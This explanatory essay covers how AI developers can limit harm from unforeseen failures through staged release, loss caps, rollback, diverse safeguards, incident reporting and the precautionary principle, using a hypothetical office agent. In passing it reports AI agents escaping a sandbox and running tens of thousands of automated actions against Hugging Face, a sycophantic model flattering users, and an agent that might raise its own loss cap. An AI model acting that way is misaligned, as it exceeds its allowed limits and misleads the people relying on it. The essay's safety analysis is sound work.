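A bank that caps cash withdrawals at $500 a day limits its losses from stolen cards and from kinds of fraud it has not foreseen. Developers can similarly protect people from hazards they have not identified by restricting how much an AI system does, how much damage it can do or how long its mistakes last. These measures also rest on assumptions, but mostly about the size of the harm rather than its cause.

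### Staged release

Suppose the office agent's developers first release it to a few customers, who give it 100,000 tasks a month. The chance that it destroys irreplaceable records in any one month is then 1%. If they released it to everyone instead, and it received 10 million tasks a month, the chance would be 63%. The limited release lowers the monthly risk even if the developers have never thought of a clash between agents.

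A small release usually delays the first disaster but doesn't make each task safer. The first disaster comes after 10 million tasks on average, which takes about eight years at 100,000 tasks a month and one month at 10 million. The value of the extra time depends on what the developers can learn from it. A clash destroys some file once in 250,000 tasks, so over six months at the slower pace they have a 91% chance of seeing at least one lost file and a 6% chance of losing the records. If the hazard had no milder form, the six months would probably pass without an incident, and 600,000 clean tasks would show only that the disaster rate is below about 1 in 200,000.

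A small rollout stage may also lack the conditions that cause the failure. A customer with a few agents has far fewer pairs of agents that could clash than a customer with a hundred. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well when its fleet and the blackouts were smaller.

A small trial can also mislead, as one did when its users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has since planned an extra "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback before launch. This should be more informative than thumbs-up ratings, but the volunteers may not resemble the distressed users whom a flattering model could harm most.

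### How far to expand after a quiet stage

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to decide how fast a release can grow. Bishop and colleagues calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that a decision maker can expect, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, to be free of accidents.

The decision maker first states a probability, P, that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Conservative Bayesian inference then assumes the worst about the remaining cases. Write x for the chance that a faulty system would have survived its operation so far, and k for the length of the next stage as a multiple of that past operation. The probability that the next stage is free of accidents is:

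[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A very dangerous system would already have failed, and a nearly safe one would probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. With P = 92% and k = 5, the worst case is an x of about 69%, for which the formula gives just over 95%.

| Confidence before release that there is no dangerous fault | Longest next stage at 95% confidence |
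|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past operation |
| 82% | equal to past operation |
| 92% | 5 times past operation |
| 95% | 100 times past operation |

Suppose the office agent's developers start at 92%, and each stage lasts six months. The last column below gives the chance that an agent with the 1 in 10 million fault would have destroyed records by the end of each stage. This column is not part of the method.

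| Stage | Tasks a month | Total tasks if all goes well | Further tasks within the horizon | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 3 million | 6% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 3.6 million | 18 million | 30% |
| 3 | 3 million | 21.6 million | 108 million | 88% |

If the developers went straight from the first stage to 10 million tasks a month, they would pass the horizon in nine days. But even the slower plan has an 88% chance of ending in disaster within 18 months. The 95% is consistent with this because it is an average over many systems, most of which don't have the fault. The office agent does have it, so the developers' confidence was misplaced from the start.

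Such confidence has often been wrong. Bishop and his co-authors mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The later *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples.

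A growing fleet also shortens the horizon. In one example, a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If it adds only 3 a month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for early operation, with a small failure rate instead of zero. Even one accident would completely undermine the confidence gained. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries evidence over from an earlier version if the change was an improvement. That is a large assumption for an AI agent,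 since OpenAI mistakenly expected its GPT-4o update to be an improvement.

### Caps on irreversible loss

Suppose the file server lets the office agent permanently destroy files worth at most $10,000. The expected loss per task is then:

1/10,000,000 × $10,000 = $0.001

The expected loss is now a tenth of a cent, compared with $5.00 before. Acting at once is worth $0.999 and asking is worth $0.90, so the agent can safely act. The cap also makes testing manageable. Acting is now the better choice if the agent causes a $10,000 loss less than once in 100,000 tasks. The developers can support the claim that the rate is this low with 300,000 tests without such a loss, whereas without the cap they needed 1.5 billion.

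The cap has to apply to total losses rather than to each action, because 5,000 deletions of $10,000 each would cost $50 million. An agent can act very quickly. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's agents carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions" against Hugging Face. The server must also control the cap, because an agent that controlled it might raise it.

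Someone also has to value the files correctly. If the server lists the only copy of a patent application as a $5 document, the cap won't protect it. A cap on deletion doesn't limit the harm if the agent emails the records to a stranger.

A sandbox is an extreme form of loss cap, because developers can fill it with worthless files and let an agent destroy them all. But it limits losses only while the agent stays inside, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox.

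### Reversibility and rollback

Another option is to make the agent's actions reversible. Suppose deleted files go to a holding area for 30 days, and employees notice 99% of serious losses in that time. The expected loss falls from $5.00 to $0.05 per task, so acting is worth $0.95. If employees noticed fewer than 98%, asking would again be better.

The holding area would have made the clash between agents harmless, because both copies of the file would still have been there. It would not save a tax record that nobody opens until an audit two years later. The safeguard also works only if the agent cannot empty the holding area, and the developers would have to check this again whenever a customer connected a new tool.

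Developers can also roll back a system to an earlier version. OpenAI took about a day to do this with GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The rollback could not reverse decisions that people had already made on the new model's advice.

Jin and Lee recommend building reversal into AI systems themselves. Researchers have developed language models that can backtrack to an earlier point and try another route when they detect an error in their reasoning or an unsafe passage in their answer. Backtracking can't recall an email that a model has already sent, or correct an error that it doesn't detect.

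### Safeguards that differ in kind

Safeguards with a common weakness can fail together, so several similar ones may add little protection. A second AI model that reviews the office agent's deletions might make the same mistakes as the agent, but a disconnected backup would not, because it doesn't judge whether a deletion is sensible. Both safeguards could still fail from the same cause, for example if the agent were overwriting records with errors and the backup copied them.

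Another safeguard is a "backup claim", a weaker limit on the failure rate that holds even if the main safety argument is wrong. Strigini (2025) considers engineers who are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but who fear that it otherwise fails once in 100. Their overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because of the 10% chance that they are wrong. If other evidence shows that the failure rate would be at most 1 in 10,000 even in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini points out that safety analyses often contain unused facts that could support a backup claim.

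Self-driving cars usually have a separate safety monitor. A simple one might brake whenever a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. Bishop and colleagues think engineers could thoroughly verify such a monitor for use in a mine, but they doubt that simple rules can cover everything that happens in traffic.

AI companies put filters around their models to block harmful answers. Jin and Lee note that these catch only known attacks and new ones that resemble them. The filters can also fail for mundane reasons. In one case, a single setting switched off both Anthropic's filters and the logging that could have revealed the problem. Monitoring can also catch some unforeseen failures if someone recognises the trouble and can intervene in time.

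### Safety margins

Engineers allow for surprises by building in more strength or capacity than the known hazards require. If Waymo had kept enough remote staff to handle several times its previous peak in requests, they might have coped with the San Francisco blackout even if nobody had predicted it. The same staff could have helped in a flood, but they would have been useless if the cars had lost their connection to the control centre.

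In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) explain why safety margins are often worthwhile. Harm to anything fragile grows faster than its cause, so a 10-metre fall injures a person more than ten times as badly as a 1-metre fall. Staying well below the breaking point therefore prevents a disproportionate share of the damage.

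This argument is less convincing for software, which doesn't usually fail from heavy load. Margins are easier to provide for staff, spare servers and money than for an agent's judgment. AI companies do use a kind of margin for dangerous capabilities by setting a warning threshold below the level they fear. The threshold gives them time only if they notice when a model crosses it, and METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one.

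### Incident reporting

Reporting the first accident of a new kind can help other companies avoid a second. A reporting rule works best against unforeseen hazards if it specifies outcomes, such as "any unintended permanent loss of data". A rule about agents that malfunction might not cover a clash between two agents that both worked as designed.

A shared scheme also collects rare events faster. At 100,000 tasks a month, one developer would see a clash destroy a file about once every two and a half months. Twenty developers with similar agents would together see eight such losses a month.

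In aviation, airlines and others must report severe incidents as well as accidents. Bishop and colleagues observe that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades that such schemes have operated. Aircraft and training also improved during that time, so the trend doesn't show how much of the fall is due to reporting.

Reporting on AI still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a public technical report but at first gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI later published the report.

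Jin and Lee propose an AI version of CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Researchers who found a flaw would first tell the affected company, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. Companies with confidential data could share a general description of the problem without the underlying records. This process may work less well for AI models than for ordinary software, because a developer may not know how to fix a model's behaviour before the deadline.

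### Jin and Lee's antifragility proposal

A robust system withstands a shock, and a resilient one recovers from it. Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks. Jin and Lee want AI developers to aim for this by continuing to expose their systems to controlled shocks after release.

They describe two loops of learning. In the fast loop, developers improve a system's behaviour within their current model of the world. In the slow loop, they and the wider AI community revise that model when a test or incident reveals something missing from it. The office agent might learn to find duplicate files more quickly in the fast loop, but its developers would add the possibility of a clash to their model in the slow loop.

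To measure progress, Jin and Lee use regret, a standard quantity in the theory of learning. Let Δ(t) be the robustness gap at step t of the slow loop, averaged over the versions of the system that the fast loop produces. Regret after T steps is the average gap so far:

R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T

A system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, and fragile if R(T) rises. For example, the office agent loses $4.90 per task when it acts without asking. If the developers correct this after three months, its regret falls from $4.90 to $2.45 after six months and to about $1.20 after a year. Regret keeps falling even if the developers learn nothing else, so falling regret is weak evidence that a system keeps improving.

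Developers also don't know enough about the real world to calculate the true gap, so Jin and Lee allow them to compare the system with the best behaviour according to the best model available at the time. But then the office agent's measured regret is zero until someone discovers the clash. If that happens in the fourth month, before the repair, measured regret jumps to about $1.20. A company that looks for hazards would therefore appear more fragile for a while than one that never looks, whose measured regret would stay at zero.

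Jin and Lee admit that reliably reducing the gap is an open problem. Their practical checklist is easier to use. It begins with four warning signs: a developer relies on one passed test, ignores change over time, treats attackers as if they never adapt, or collects no feedback after release. It then recommends nine steps:

1. Help systems recover from internal errors.
2. Revise the shared model of threats after each discovery.
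3. Test regularly, with outside teams.
4. Track regret over time instead of a single pass or fail.
5. Prepare for sparse feedback with anomaly detection, fallback modes and simulations.
6. Explore supposedly impossible situations in a sandbox.
7. Review deployed systems at set intervals.
8. Replace fixed benchmarks with ones that change.
9. Share knowledge of vulnerabilities among researchers, companies and regulators.

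Recovery mechanisms and fallback modes can limit harm before anyone understands the cause. Most of the other steps help people discover hazards sooner, but that wouldn't be enough if developers drew too narrow a lesson, as OpenAI did when it closed only one route between its agents. Jin and Lee call the cycle of surprises and specific repairs a "fragility trap".

### Can developers learn from shocks safely?

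If a catastrophe kills people or destroys the only copy of something, developers learn from it too late. Jin and Lee reply that developers can learn from near misses, small failures and simulations instead. This is a good answer for the clash, which usually destroys something replaceable first. It doesn't help with a fault that causes no trouble until it erases a whole archive, unless a simulation happens to reproduce that fault.

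One difficulty is that a group can benefit from harm to its members. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics as a species because the susceptible ones die. In the same way, the AI industry might become safer after one hospital loses its patient records, but the hospital would still have lost them.

Critics can also object that deliberately stressing a live system is dangerous. Jin and Lee agree that it can be, and do not want to replace ordinary safeguards. They recommend realistic simulations first, such as a test network for a power grid. If a live test is the only option, developers should start with a few users or an unimportant task, obtain consent and have a fallback ready.

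These are sensible precautions, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI thought it had contained. The more capable an agent is, the more its developers need to treat a stress test as a small deployment, with its own limit on losses and a way to stop it. Simulations are safer but contain only what someone put in them, so a simulated office with one agent would never produce a clash between agents.

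### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues argue that society should not learn by trial and error when an error could be the last. Their version of the precautionary principle applies to actions suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment as a whole. Such an action should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters must provide the proof.

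Taleb and colleagues base their argument on the difference between local harm and ruin, meaning irreversible harm to an entire system. If people repeatedly take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, they have a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 repetitions and more than 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely harmful, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks of local harm, such as small-scale nuclear power, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably.

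The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learned enough to halve it after each repetition, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Learning can therefore make repeated risks acceptable, but only if it is fast and comes from something other than ruin.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions create risks too. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from harmful drugs but delays drugs that would save others. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Banning genetically modified food might deprive poor countries of "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A.

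Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein ignores the distinction between local harm and global ruin. That is a good answer for medicines, since delaying a drug can kill many people but not everyone. Instead of golden rice, they prefer remedies such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. They answer the complaint that nobody could cross a road under their principle by saying that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else.

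Their reply fails when both options could lead to ruin. An advanced AI system might help someone start a devastating pandemic, but it might also help scientists stop one. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by each option's probability of ruin gives infinity both times, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either option. Someone still has to judge which option is more likely to end in ruin, as Sunstein would expect.

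Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, describes the rule of always eliminating the worst possible outcome as generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but attractive under certain conditions. In another essay, *'We simply do not know'*, he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains", and remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as examples of dangers that call for this rule. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable where a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether benefits should count when ruin is possible.

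The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to the existential threat from AI and examines whether the principle requires governments to regulate AI or only justifies regulation.

The office agent's $50 million loss is local, so Taleb and Sunstein would both allow its developers to weigh costs against benefits. A million copies that receive the same faulty update on one night are closer to the connected systems that Taleb and colleagues fear. They prefer to add barriers that stop a failure from spreading, or to remove the connections that spread it. For example, the developers could update customers in separate groups and wait between groups.

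Taleb and colleagues also recommend spreading exposure over many unrelated sources of risk, and cite the nineteenth-century potato famine as a case in which reliance on one crop made ruin more likely. A hospital group could follow this advice by buying agents from several suppliers, but it would gain much less protection if all the suppliers built their agents on the same model.
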